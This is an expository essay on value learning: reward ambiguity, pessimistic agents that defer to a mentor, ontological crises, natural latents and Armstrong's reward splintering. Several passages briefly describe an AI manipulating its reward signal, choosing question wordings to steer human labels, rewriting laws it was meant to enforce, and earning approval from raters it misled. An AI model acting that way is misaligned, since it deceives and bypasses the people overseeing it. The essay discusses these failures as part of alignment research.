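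An agent that knows nothing about its reward function can lose a lot of reward. If it must press one of two buttons and the rewards lie between −1 and +1, pressing the left button could earn 2 points less than pressing the right one. Tossing a coin could lose 1 point on average, and no policy guarantees a smaller average loss. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a more general theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues, which shows that for any policy, some reward function makes the agent's loss at least half the worst possible.

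Inverse reward design avoids this ambiguity only by assuming that β is positive. Reversing the signs of both β and w leaves the product β · w unchanged, so the probability of every proxy stays the same. Alice's function is therefore equally good evidence that she is a skilled designer who dislikes grass and that she is a perverse one who loves it. Everyone would choose the first reading, but that choice depends on a premise that isn't in anything she wrote. Armstrong and Mindermann call such premises normative assumptions. They note that people often agree about each other's mistakes, so people must share some of these assumptions, and they hope that a small set will be enough to learn the rest from data.

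### Ratings from people who misjudge what they see

One useful assumption is about what a person believed when giving feedback. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes an earlier experiment in which people watched videos of a simulated robot hand and sometimes approved because it seemed to have grasped a ball, when it was only in front of the ball. A learner that knew what they believed could attribute their approval to grasping.

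In Lang and Forré's model, a rating is the sum of each feature's value to the person times the strength at which the person believes the feature is present. In one example, a child rates four stories:

| Story | Rule-breaking | Non-linear telling | Scariness | Moral lessons | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −3 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

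Stories 2 and 4 together show that non-linear telling is worth 2 and moral lessons −1. Story 1 then shows that rule-breaking is worth −2, and story 3 shows that scariness is worth 1. These four ratings are enough to predict the child's opinion of any story.

The ambiguity disappears when the features of every possible case can be built, by adding and scaling, from the features the person believed the rated cases had. Prior knowledge can make up for missing ratings. If children who like scariness are known to dislike moral lessons equally strongly, the learner doesn't need story 3. But if "scariness" splits into monsters and lost parents, there are five unknown values and only four ratings, so the learner needs another rating or assumption.

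In a second example, a programmer rates four pieces of code and misses the only security hole. The feature "security hole" is then 0 in everything she believes she has seen, so her ratings fit any reward for security holes, including a positive one, and a learner could end up rewarding them. Her beliefs create the ambiguity here, as the lava-free training ground did for Alice. Adding one piece of code in which she notices a hole removes the ambiguity, and her earlier oversight does no harm, provided the learner knows that she missed the first hole.

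That is a lot to know, and Armstrong and Mindermann's argument implies that a learner cannot infer it from the ratings alone. Lang and Forré relax the requirement so that the learner needs only a model that can represent any values and ratings the true belief model could produce, and that leaves no ambiguity of its own. They suggest building one from large pretrained AI models, but their work is theoretical and they have not tested this.

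### Pessimism about whole worlds

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, extend worst-case planning from reward functions to complete models of the world, including the rewards. Their agent keeps its most probable models, adding them in order until their combined probability exceeds a chosen threshold, say 95%. It then follows the policy with the best worst-case result across these models.

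The agent can also let a mentor act in its place. At each step it randomly draws one model of the world and one model of the mentor, and uses them to estimate how well the mentor would do. It defers to the mentor if that estimate exceeds its own worst case by more than a random margin, or if that worst case is zero. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least about as well as the mentor and that the probability of deferring goes to zero. They assume that the true world and the mentor's policy are among the models the agent considers, and that actual rewards stay above some positive minimum.

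Their main safety theorem is that, for any event a program can recognise within certain limits on time and memory, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the first to cause it. The designers don't have to describe the event or even think of it.

The proof uses a hypothetical copy of the true world that behaves identically until the event occurs, then gives zero reward forever. Until the event happens, no observation can count against the copy. If the agent keeps the copy among its top models, any action that causes the event has a worst case of zero, so the agent does something else or defers. Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior used the same kind of imaginary punishment to trap AIXI in a foolish policy, but here it deters the agent from causing the event.

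The theorem also applies to good and harmless events, which is a drawback. Crossing the new paving for the first time is unprecedented, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent leaves it to the mentor. Once the mentor has crossed and nothing bad has happened, the agent can cross too. But the agent defers to the mentor less and less often, so paving that appears late may stay unused.

The agent's pessimism is set by q, the share of probability its models must cover. The probability that the agent causes the event is at most (1 − q)/(c · v), where v is the starting weight of the true world and c is the weight of the punishing copy relative to the true world. If v is one in a million and c is one in a thousand, q must be 99.999999999% to keep the risk below 1%. Cohen and Hutter reply that the agent could first learn from many steps chosen by the mentor, which would raise v. Even with v close to 1,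 q would have to be 99.999%, because experience cannot raise c before the event has happened.

At lower settings, the agent may ignore a possible disaster. If lava has a 1% chance of being terrible and a 99% chance of being harmless, an agent set to 95% keeps only the harmless model and crosses, however terrible the lava is in the model it discarded. At 99.5% it keeps both models and refuses to cross. Too much caution also causes problems. Cohen and Hutter cite a 2003 study in which Chris Gaskett found that extreme pessimism in a worst-case form of Q-learning did more harm than good.

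Armstrong complained in 2020 that it is unclear how conservative such methods are and that people cannot easily calibrate them. He would rather have a system become cautious when one of its concepts splinters. Cohen had partly conceded the point about calibration in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, a forum post with the same title as the paper. He wrote that a more pessimistic agent needs more observations before it starts to act, and that he did not know how useful the agent would be at the level of pessimism people would want.

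Armstrong's criticism is less convincing about timing, because the agent's rule does specify when to defer. Suppose the agent encounters an unsmiling face captioned "HAPPY". If it still keeps both the "smile" and "caption" models, the worst-case value of taking that picture is low, so the agent becomes cautious when it should. If the correct model has fallen outside the top 95%, the agent detects nothing unusual and takes the picture.

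## What happens to a goal when the learner replaces its model of the world?

Alice's robot considers many reward functions, but they all weight the same features, such as grass and lava. If the robot later describes the ground by its temperature and chemistry instead, those weights no longer apply to anything. Soares's diamond maker lost its goal in this way when its new physics contained no carbon atoms. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) was an early attempt at a general remedy.

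### Which agents face a crisis

An agent's ontology is the set of states and objects that its model uses to describe the world. An agent can face an ontological crisis if its utility function assigns values to those states or objects and the agent can replace the ontology. In De Blanc's example, which resembles the diamond maker, an agent has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms, and then adopts quantum physics.

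Designers could avoid the problem by never letting the ontology change, but this would make the agent much less capable. They could also define the goal by what the agent perceives, as AIXI's designer did, but de Blanc objects that the agent may then manipulate its reward signal. He prefers that programmers write an ontology they understand, assign values to its states, and find a systematic way to carry those values into better models. Programmers may not understand an ontology the agent has learned, so they can't simply assign the values again.

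### Matching new states to old ones

The method works on finite-state models, in which the world is in one of a limited number of hidden states. At each step the agent acts, and the world moves to a state that depends on the previous state, the action and chance. The agent then gets a sensor reading, and the probability of each possible reading depends only on the new state.

De Blanc looks for a map φ that matches each new state with a probability distribution over the old ones. The value of a new state is then an average of old values:

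U_new(s) = Σ φ(o | s) · U_old(o), summed over the old states o.

He wants the map to depend only on the structure of the two models, not on the names of their states. If the models have the same structure, the map should match their states one to one, and if their structures are nearly the same, the match should be nearly one to one. He therefore adds a second map, φ⁻¹, from old states to new ones, and asks how well each model can simulate the other. To predict an action's effect in the new model, one can translate the present state with φ, apply the old model's rule for that action, and translate the result back with φ⁻¹. The answer should be close to the new model's direct prediction. The same should be true in the other direction, and matched states should give similar sensor readings.

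De Blanc measures closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly one probability distribution approximates another. If the new model is certain about the next state, the divergence is minus the logarithm of the probability that the detour through the old model assigns to that state. In bits, the divergence is 0 for a probability of 1, 1 for a probability of 1/2, and 2 for 1/4. A program adds up these divergences and adjusts both maps to make the total as small as it can.

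### A corridor with one cell too many

De Blanc tested the method on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells. It can move left or right, and its sensor shows whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. Its goal is to stand at the right end. The agent then discovers that the corridor has five cells.

The program started from ten random pairs of maps and improved each by small steps. The best result matches the new ends with the old ends, new cell 2 with old cell 2, and new cell 4 with old cell 3. It splits the new middle cell almost evenly, with a probability of 0.503 for old cell 2 and 0.496 for old cell 3.

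No map can make a four-cell corridor behave exactly like a five-cell one. De Blanc's published maps give these predictions for a move to the right:

| Starting cell | True next cell | Probability of that cell, predicted through the old model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 71.5% |
| 2 | 3 | 28.3% |
| 3 | 4 | 36.0% |
| 4 | 5 | 100% |
| 5 | 5 (wall) | 100% |

The second row is the least accurate. New cell 2 maps to old cell 2, and a move to the right leads to old cell 3. But φ⁻¹ maps old cell 3 to new cell 4 with probability 71.5%, so the correct answer, new cell 3, gets only 28.3%.

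The goal of standing at the right end survives all this, because the sensor identifies the end in both models. Other goals show more of the strain. Applying the same map to two of them gives:

| Goal in the four-cell model | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 | Cell 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand at the right end | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Stand in the third cell | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Get as far right as possible (values 0, 1, 2, 3) | 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 3 |

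The result for the third cell is doubtful. In the old model that cell was two steps from the left end and one step from the right end, but no cell in the longer corridor is both. If the designers chose the third cell because a charging socket is two steps from the left end, they want the agent to go to cell 3. The agent will instead go to cell 4, where it gets full value. Only the half value for cell 3 reflects the other reading of the goal, and the method has no step at which the agent would notice this and ask which reading the designers meant.

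De Blanc's program also found several local optima, meaning maps that no small change improves, and he published the best of them. Even a perfect search would sometimes find several maps tied for best. Suppose a model has two hidden states for a person, "happy" and "polite". Both produce a smile, neither ever turns into the other, and only "happy" has any value. If the new model has two states that behave in the same way, one map matches "happy" with the first and another matches it with the second. Both maps get a perfect score of zero, but they give the agent opposite goals. The method compares only how states behave, so it can't distinguish states that differ only in how much people value them.

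A more detailed model can also leave a goal too coarse. Suppose the new model divides each of four old cells into ten, and the map matches every small cell with the old cell that contained it. An agent meant to move as far right as possible then reaches full value at the 31st small cell, so it has no reason to continue to the 40th.

De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large ontologies. He also leaves open what to do if the agent gets new sensors, or if the new model has steps of a different length or continuous states.

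### Can a Bayesian agent abandon its ontology?

In a forum discussion of ontological crises, one participant objected that an agent can never abandon its ontology if its prior and utility function are both defined in terms of that ontology. Every hypothesis the agent can consider uses the old terms. Either no hypothesis fits the new observations and the agent becomes more and more confused, or one describes the new facts by combining old concepts. The utility function still applies in both cases, although it may no longer match what the designers meant.

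The corridor can illustrate both outcomes. Suppose a Bayesian agent considers only four-cell corridors in which moves sometimes fail. Crossing the real corridor takes four moves instead of three, so the best hypothesis is that a quarter of all moves fail. Under this hypothesis, the readings from one ordinary crossing have a probability of only about 21%, and those from ten such crossings in a row have a probability of about 1 in 6 million. The agent still keeps the hypothesis because no other hypothesis it considers fits the readings better.

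With a richer prior, the agent can suppose that there are four cells and that either the second or the third is twice as long as the others. Both hypotheses predict every reading perfectly, so no observation can show which is true. The difference matters if the agent's goal is to stand in the third cell, because real cell 4 is part of the third cell under both hypotheses, while real cell 3 is part of it only if the third cell is the long one. If the agent gives the two hypotheses equal weight, real cell 4 is worth 1 and real cell 3 is worth 0.5, almost exactly the values that de Blanc's map gives. The agent's goal is therefore still ambiguous, even though the agent never has a crisis.

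*Ontology identification* describes a more extreme case, a diamond-making agent whose hypotheses are all simulations of classical atomic physics as understood around 1900. The real universe is nuclear and quantum-mechanical. Such an agent could predict well by supposing that a giant computer, built from classical atoms, is simulating a quantum world and sending the results to the agent's camera. The utility function would still count carbon atoms, but only those in the imaginary world around the computer, so it would not count real diamonds.

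The objection is therefore right about agents with a fixed prior in a single ontology. De Blanc himself suggests a similar design, in which programmers define a family of ontologies and translate the utility function into all of them before they switch the agent on. The agent has a complete utility function from the start, provided the family contains every model it will ever need.

The objection does not apply to an agent that exchanges one model for another, as de Blanc's corridor agent does, or to a neural network that develops new internal features as it trains. It also does not apply to feature reinforcement learning, where the agent can switch to a different map Φ, or to DynamicHedgeAIXI, where human experts can add models in terms that the first models lacked. An agent with the universal prior always works within the same hypothesis class, but the programs in that class have no common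 terms in which designers could write a utility function. The participant who raised the objection also thought it unlikely that anyone would build an agent whose prior and utility function share one ontology.

### Concepts that different models must share

De Blanc's method needs both models before it can start. More recent work looks for concepts that are guaranteed to have a counterpart in any good later model. Concepts don't automatically have such counterparts. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* points out that a person and a neural network could make very similar predictions with internal concepts so different that no faithful mapping exists between them.

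A latent is a variable that a model uses to explain observations without observing it directly, such as the bias of a coin. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, consider two models that give the same probabilities to everything an observer might see in two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. They call a latent Λ natural if it meets two conditions:

- **Mediation:** for any given value of Λ, X₁ carries no further information about X₂.
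- **Redundancy:** an observer can work out Λ from X₁ alone, and also from X₂ alone.

The temperature of a gas in equilibrium is an example. An observer can work out the temperature from any moderately large chunk of the gas, and once they know it, the molecules in one chunk give them no more information about the molecules in a distant chunk.

Wentworth and Lorell prove that if Λ is natural, the other model's latents determine it, as long as those latents also meet the mediation condition. Such latents account for the whole connection between X₁ and X₂, so they must contain any information that the two parts share. This includes Λ, because either part alone is enough to determine it.

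They also prove that no weaker condition would be enough. The other model could use X₁ itself as its latent, since X₁ trivially accounts for its own connection with X₂, and it could equally use X₂. So if Λ must be calculable from any latent the other model might use, it must be calculable from X₁ alone and from X₂ alone, which is the redundancy condition.

Real concepts meet the conditions only approximately, so Wentworth and Lorell measure the failures in bits. If mediation fails by ε_med and redundancy by ε_red, the other model's latents leave at most ε_med + 2ε_red bits of uncertainty about Λ. In their example, someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times and then another 1,000 times. The second batch nearly always shows whether heads or tails came up more often in the first, and leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty on average, mostly from coins that are almost fair. The flips are independent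 given the bias, so ε_med is zero, and knowing the bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about which side came up more often in the first batch.

In the corridor, suppose the agent has a camera and a touch sensor, and each shows whether the agent is at the left end, at the right end or between them. "At the right end" is part of a natural latent over the two sensors. If the old and new models give the same probabilities to each pair of readings, the theorem guarantees that this concept carries over to the new model. "In the third cell" fails the redundancy condition because neither sensor distinguishes the second cell from the third.

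An observer could instead choose past readings as X₁ and future readings as X₂. After visiting either end, the agent can work out its cell by counting moves, so in the old model the cell would be a natural latent. But the theorem requires the two models to make the same predictions, and they predict different futures because a crossing takes three moves in one and four in the other.

### The state of the theory in 2026

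The requirement that both models make the same predictions is a serious limitation, because learners usually change models to predict better. Wentworth and Lorell restrict their claim about scientific theories to parts of the world that the old theory predicted correctly. Even there, the two models will rarely agree exactly. In the comments on the forum version of *Natural Latents*, one of the two researchers acknowledged that the theorems can fail if the models agree only approximately. A version based on Solomonoff's theory of prediction avoids this problem.

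Wentworth and Lorell have also worked with a looser kind of natural latent, called stochastic, which may contain random noise that no observation reveals. Stochastic latents are easier to test for in data, but deterministic ones give a cleaner guarantee of translation. In August 2025, they announced in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* that whenever an approximate stochastic latent exists, a deterministic one exists with errors at most about nine times as large. Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood found a flaw in an intermediate step that October. Lorell (2025), in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence*, repaired that step for a different measure of error, but this did not restore the main result.

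Lorell published a valid proof in August 2026, in *Redux stochastic natural latent implies deterministic*. He had spent about a month getting large language models to write it in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The multiplier was now 1,771, so a stochastic latent with a total error of 0.001 bits guarantees a deterministic one with a total error of at most 1.77 bits. This bound is useless if X₁ and X₂ share only one bit of information, because a constant latent would then have an error of one bit. Commenters soon reduced the multiplier to 698 and then to 96, which lowers the bound to 0.096 bits. One of them reported that the smallest possible multiplier is at least 1.948, and extended the result to more than two observables. The translation theorems never depended on this proof.

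*A summary of Condensation and its relation to Natural Latents* (March 2026) compares the theory of natural latents with condensation, another account of when two agents will use the same latents.

### What natural latents would do for "happy"

For a value concept, the redundancy condition is the hardest to meet. Suppose half of all people are happy, X₁ and X₂ are two photographs of the same person, and each photograph alone leaves a 10% chance of misjudging whether the person is happy, which is 0.47 bits of uncertainty. Even with perfect mediation, the theorem only guarantees that a new model leaves at most 0.94 bits of uncertainty about whether the person is happy, out of a possible 1. If the chance of misjudging were 1%, the bound would be 0.16 bits. One commenter on *Natural Latents* made the general point that people often care about things that ordinary sensors do not come close to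 determining.

The captioned pictures raise a different problem. In the training collection, the face and the caption each reveal the same thing. If nothing else connects them, this shared information is a natural latent, and any later model that explains the connection will contain it. Once the phone app stamps "HAPPY" on every picture, the caption no longer reveals anything about the face, so the two no longer share that latent. The theorem guarantees that a new model can still express the old concept for the old pictures, but it doesn't determine whether an unsmiling face captioned "HAPPY" should count as an example of that concept.

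People would also still have to find out which latent a word refers to, which Wentworth and Lorell describe as hard work. They are optimistic that shared concepts are common, partly because babies learn new words from a handful of examples and so must already have most of the candidate meanings in mind. They add that neural networks seem to contain many concepts that people recognise. Present networks learn mostly from human text and pictures, though, so they are weaker evidence about what an AI system would do after moving well beyond human models. In the discussion under the forum version, the reply to a question about safety applications was that anyone trying to apply the theory directly to large language models is probably "very deeply confused".

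## How can a learner tell that a concept has split, and what can it do then?

Natural latents can show that an old concept survives in a new model, but not which of several surviving concepts a person's instruction was about. To address this, the learner in Armstrong's 2020 proposal compares its old model with its new one and looks for sensible ways to restate the old reward function in the new terms. If it finds several and they disagree, the concept has split.

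### Models and refinements

Armstrong describes a model by its features F, the environments E in which it is meant to work, and the probabilities Q that connect the features. Each environment is a set of feature values. In a model of an ideal gas, for instance, the features are pressure, volume, temperature and amount of gas. Q is the ideal gas law, which gives any one of these from the other three. E covers ordinary temperatures and pressures, because the law fails for strongly compressed gases.

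The description is deliberately loose because Armstrong wanted a framework in which a learner could move between very different models. AIXI, for example, predicts its next percept, while general relativity constrains the shape of space and time and has no time steps. Both assign probabilities to some facts given others.

A new model M* = (F*, E*, Q*) is a refinement of M if it covers all the old environments and does at least as well by some chosen standard, such as accuracy or simplicity. A map q links the two models. It takes a new environment back to the old one it corresponds to, and every old environment must have at least one counterpart. Some new environments may have no old counterpart, because the old model never covered them. To compare the two models fairly, Armstrong uses the new one to make the old one's predictions:

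Q*₀(E₁ | E₂) = Q*(q⁻¹(E₁) | q⁻¹(E₂))

Here E₁ and E₂ are groups of old environments, and q⁻¹(E₁) is the group of all new environments that correspond to E₁. The new model passes if Q*₀ is at least as good as Q.

The refined gas model has one more feature, the volume that the molecules in a mole of gas take up themselves. This volume differs from gas to gas, so the model can use the van der Waals equation, which predicts a slightly different pressure for each. The map q simply drops the extra feature. For one mole at 300 K (27 °C), the standard constants give these pressures in bar:

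| Volume | Ideal gas law | Van der Waals, nitrogen | Van der Waals, carbon dioxide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 litres | 0.998 | 0.997 | 0.994 |
| 1 litre | 24.9 | 24.6 | 22.4 |

At 25 litres the two models nearly agree. At 1 litre the old model is off by about 10% for carbon dioxide, which is why E excludes compressed gases. A machine that has to keep a tank below 20 bar can switch to the new model without trouble, because the new model still includes pressure, so the goal keeps its meaning.

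### When "red" and "cube" give different totals

A refactoring restates an old reward function R in the new features. It has to agree with R wherever the old model applied:

R*(e*) = R(q(e*)) for every new environment e* that has an old counterpart.

Armstrong borrows an example from Eliezer Yudkowsky in which a machine has to recognise two kinds of object. "Bleggs" are blue eggs with a furry surface that glow in the dark and contain vanadium. "Rubes" are smooth red cubes that don't glow and contain palladium. The machine starts with only colour and texture as features, and its reward is the number of red objects. A refined model adds shape and glow.

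Counting red objects is still a valid refactoring, but so is counting smooth objects, cubes, or objects that stay dark. So is any weighted sum of these four counts whose weights add up to 1, even if some weights are negative. One of Armstrong's examples gives an object 1 point for being a cube and half a point each for being smooth and staying dark, then subtracts 1 for being red. Every rube still scores 1 and every blegg 0, even though the example subtracts a point for red, which is a rube trait.

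A training box might hold 10 rubes and 10 bleggs. A later crate might hold the same 20 objects, plus 3 red eggs that are otherwise like bleggs and 5 blue cubes that are otherwise like rubes.

| Rule | Training box | Later crate |
|---|---|---|
| Count red objects | 10 | 13 |
| Count cubes | 10 | 15 |
| Half of each count | 10 | 14 |
| Cube + ½ smooth + ½ dark − red | 10 | 17 |

All four rules fit the training box perfectly, but each scores the crate differently. The backwards rule gives −1 for each red egg and +2 for each blue cube. It would have done no harm while the features still occurred together, because a machine that could detect only that an object was red would infer from Q that it was also a smooth, dark cube, and would score it correctly.

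New features don't always cause a split. If some rubes turn out to be reddish purple and some bleggs bluish purple, the machine must handle four colours instead of two. But as long as every reddish object is a smooth dark cube, counting reddish objects still gives the same total as counting cubes.

### Why only "natural" restatements count

The definition so far is much too sensitive. If the factory makes one more ordinary rube, "count the red objects" and "count the red objects except that rube" agree about everything in the old model but disagree about the new rube, so the reward has technically split. The reward also splits if the training box sits for a few more seconds, because a rule can make an exception for those seconds too.

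Armstrong therefore considers only natural refactorings, which must closely match the old reward on the old environments and have a simple definition in terms of new features that are themselves simple. A refinement splinters the reward if at least two natural refactorings clearly disagree. Under an earlier draft of the definition, the reward splintered unless there was exactly one natural refactoring, so cases with none also counted, such as a diamond maker that can't find anything like carbon in its new physics.

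He admits that the definition is full of "weaselly terms", since it doesn't specify how simple or how close is enough. He suggests measuring degrees of naturalness and splintering instead of drawing a sharp line.

Simplicity also depends on the features a learner uses. If the training room was always at 20 °C, a rule that counts rubes fits the training data as well as one that also subtracts a point for each degree away from 20. The second rule has to specify the number 20 if the model has the feature "temperature", but it needs almost nothing extra if the model has the feature "divergence from standard temperature" instead. The universal prior had the same weakness.

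In episode 18 of the podcast AXRP (2022), host Daniel Filan raised a version of this problem with Armstrong. Nearly every day, the Bitcoin blockchain, a public record of transactions, is longer than it has ever been. Past evidence can't rule out that someone who wants a high bank balance wants it high only until the blockchain reaches a certain length, and low afterwards. Armstrong agreed that in this sense concepts splinter all the time. He would ignore such reversals unless there was some sign of one, such as the person saying they planned to cash out on a certain date. This seems fair, since scientists ignore similar reversals in physical laws. But Filan also gave the example of a change that switches off everyone's consciousness, which is likewise just a new feature in the formalism. Armstrong conceded that people use their own judgement to see that this change matters and the blockchain's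 length doesn't.

Sometimes the exception is correct. A commenter on the original proposal imagined a factory manager who keeps one rube and one blegg in a display case for visitors. A sorting robot should leave those two alone, but a preference for simple rules would exclude a rule like "sort every rube except that one." The robot could solve this by asking the manager, but only if it tracks enough features to notice the display case.

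Unlabelled data can help a learner decide which features to consider. In an example from AXRP's interview, each training picture shows two handwritten digits, one above the other, and they are either both zeros or both ones. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but a computer could equally use the upper left curve of one zero, or any of hundreds of other fragments. If new unlabelled pictures show a zero above a one, the useful split is between top and bottom. If they show the left half of one digit joined to the right half of another, the useful split is between the left and right halves. Armstrong said that he had not thought of using unlabelled data this way before his company worked on image classifiers.

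### Going back to the training data

If R** is a refactoring of R*, and R* is a refactoring of R, then R** is also a refactoring of R. But R** may not be a natural refactoring of R even if each step is natural, so a learner that updates its goal one step at a time can miss a split.

For example, all the red objects in the training box are cubes, but suppose the machine records only their colour. It then moves to a warehouse where colour and shape vary independently, and still records only colour. The only natural way to restate its reward is "count red objects". When it later begins to record shape as well, "count red objects" is still clear in the richer model, so the machine keeps using it and detects no problem.

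Going straight from the training box to the richer model gives a different result. Everything that earned a reward in the box was both red and a cube, so there are two natural restatements of the reward, which give totals of 13 and 15 for the later crate. The step-by-step machine settled on one only because it happened to record colour before shape. If it had recorded shape first, it would have ended up counting cubes, with just as little doubt.

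Armstrong concludes that a learner should always check for splits against a model of its training environment, never against its latest restatement. This can reveal problems with features that nobody noticed in training. If the machine learns to detect metals and finds many rubes with vanadium inside, it can look back, see that all the training rubes held palladium, and realise that the metal might have been what mattered. This works only if the machine has kept its training records and they contain the relevant information. Old photographs, for example, would not show which metal was inside.

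The same comparison could test people's explanations of what an AI system has learned. Researchers might believe that a system recognises pandas by white hair on the body and black hair on the arms. They could give it labelled examples of that hair pattern to confirm that its panda category matches the pattern in ordinary pictures, rather than to train it. If someone later alters a picture so that the two no longer match, the system can report that the explanation has failed.

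### How much does a split matter?

A concept can split without changing what the learner should do. *Reward splintering for AI design*, a later post, describes an AI system that gets a reward when people click "I'm happy with that interaction" and then learns that people who click nearly always smile. The reward might be for clicks or for smiles, but as long as the two go together, the same behaviour is best for both. The difference matters when smiling people leave without filling in the survey, or bored people click at random.

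The post proposes a number for this. Each candidate reward function r gets a weight

f(r) = exp(−d(r, R) − c(r)),

where d measures how badly r fits the labelled training data and c measures how complicated r is. Next, m(r) is the highest expected reward the system could get if it cared only about r. The measure of splintering is

Σ f(r) · m(r) − m(Σ f(r) · r).

The first term uses the best plan for each candidate separately, while the second uses the single plan that is best for the weighted mixture of candidates. The post describes the difference as always positive, but it is zero when one plan is best for every candidate. When the difference passes a threshold, the system treats the reward as seriously splintered.

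Suppose "red" and "cube" each have a weight of ½, and the machine can take one box from those on offer. There is always a box of 10 red eggs and a box of 10 blue cubes, and sometimes a box of rubes.

| Box of rubes on offer | Best for "red" | Best for "cube" | Best for the mixture | Splintering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 rubes | 12 | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| 8 rubes | 10 | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| None | 10 | 10 | 5 | 5 |

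Red eggs and blue cubes exist in all three rows, so the concept is equally ambiguous throughout. In the first row the ambiguity makes no difference, because the box of rubes is best either way. A KWIK learner would still have to ask about a red egg as soon as it had to classify one, whereas this machine can take the rubes and put off the question.

The threshold is hard to choose because it depends on the scale of the rewards. Doubling every reward doubles the measure without changing what anyone wants, so a threshold of 3 means nothing without a fixed scale.

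Some splits arise between two separate goals, rather than between features that used to go together. *Reward splintering for AI design* also describes a system that works as both a police officer and a social worker. In training, it gets a reward of 1 for making someone happy when no law is at stake, and a reward of 1 for enforcing the law when nobody fills in a happiness survey. Both goals are clear, but the data do not show what to do when enforcing the law makes someone unhappy. The system could add the two rewards, take the lower one, or always put the law first, and each of these rules would fit the training data.

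Learning more can also repair a split. The system might discover that its programmers' approval explains both rewards, and use approval to settle conflicts between them. A split is more worrying when the system is powerful enough to influence the law. In training, the law was fixed or changed for reasons outside the system's control, so the system could learn "enforce the law" without distinguishing catching offenders from rewriting the statutes so that fewer people count as offenders. The post recommends extra caution when the system's own actions break a correlation.

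### Asking and being careful

Human feedback is slow and expensive, and Armstrong regards a split as an excellent time to ask for it. The best question distinguishes between candidate interpretations that fit the training data well but are hard to satisfy together. If the a machine's training data fit both "red" and "cube", one human label for a red egg is enough to decide between them.

Asking people works less well as the system gets better at predicting their answers. If it knows that one wording of a question will make people favour "red" and another will make them favour "cube", it can choose its own reward function by choosing the wording, and still get people's approval. *Reward splintering for AI design* suggests collecting examples of questions, labelling some as manipulative, and having the system prefer questions unlike those. The system can also ask for more such labels. But a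 system that predicts people well enough could steer these labels too, and the post accepts that people would then have nothing left to teach it. It would have to complete the process by its own judgement, perhaps with added caution. That is a large concession, because the system would then depend entirely on what it had learned while people could still correct it.

A learner that can't ask for clarification can still act cautiously. Armstrong acknowledges that this part of the proposal is closest to inverse reward design, which uses worst-case planning. He wants caution to increase with the amount of splintering, so that a learner acts boldly when there is little and very conservatively when there is a lot. *Reward splintering for AI design* proposes combining the candidate reward functions with a smooth minimum, which gives extra weight to those with low values without considering only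 the lowest. In his AXRP interview, Armstrong mentions adding the logarithms of the candidates' rewards as another rough method.

The three boxes below show how such rules differ. The last column adds 1 to each count before taking logarithms, because the logarithm of 0 is minus infinity.

| Box | "Red" | "Cube" | Average | Worst case | Sum of logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 red eggs | 10 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 2.40 |
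| 4 rubes | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3.22 |
| 2 rubes | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.20 |

A machine that maximizes the average always takes the eggs. One that maximizes the worst case prefers even 2 rubes to the eggs, and would still prefer them to a thousand eggs. One that maximizes the sum of logarithms takes 4 rubes over the eggs, but not 2. There is no formula yet for how far a learner should move from the average towards the worst case for a given amount of splintering.

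Armstrong accepts that none of these rules helps when one candidate is the exact opposite of another, as with the bank balance that somebody might want high or low. A goal of making paperclips combines easily with a goal of human flourishing, since a world can have plenty of both, but a goal of extreme suffering does not. So the method depends on having already rejected the reversed candidates as unnatural, and careful averaging can't correct a mistake in that step.

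### Keeping the background of the training data

If a feature such as being human never varied in training, a learner can't tell from the labels whether it matters. Hibbard's smile recogniser could therefore end up rewarding animatronic figures, and Armstrong gives the similar example of a system that replaces people with cheerful humanoid robots.

Armstrong's suggestion is to have the learner prefer environments that resemble the training data in general. If Q(e) is the probability of environment e under the training model, log Q(e) is a score that gets more negative as e gets stranger. He combines it with the training reward Rτ:

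Rᴹτ(e) = (max Rτ − Rτ(e)) · log Q(e)

Here max Rτ is the highest training reward in any of the old environments. He offers this as one option among many and says it can be improved.

It fails in the case it was meant for. The table shows three environments in a model where the highest training reward is 10. The last column shows a simpler alternative, which adds half of log Q to the training reward.

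| Environment | Training reward | Q | log Q | Armstrong's formula | Reward + ½ log Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people, mostly happy | 9 | 0.1 | −2.3 | −2.3 | 7.8 |
| Ordinary people, mostly sad | 2 | 0.1 | −2.3 | −18.4 | 0.8 |
| Cheerful robots in place of people | 10 | 0.000001 | −13.8 | 0 | 3.1 |

The robots get the full training reward, so the bracket in the formula is zero, and multiplying by it removes the penalty for strangeness. Zero is the best possible score, because the formula multiplies a number that is never positive by one that is never negative. Armstrong also mentions adding the formula, with some weight α, to the original reward. This doesn't help, since the robots then score 10 + α · 0 = 10, while the happy people score 9 − 2.3α.

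The formula does worse when a new environment has a higher reward than every old one, for example because it contains more smiles than any training example did. With a reward of 12 and the same tiny Q, the formula gives (10 − 12) · (−13.8) = 27.6, so stranger environments score higher. The plain sum avoids both errors and ranks the happy people first for any weight on log Q above about 0.09. But someone has to choose that weight, which was also a problem with the pessimistic agents.

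Armstrong acknowledges that even a formula that worked as intended would be too strict. If the date is a feature, the learner would treat every day after training as unprecedented. If the people in the training data happened to share a trait, the learner would avoid people without it.

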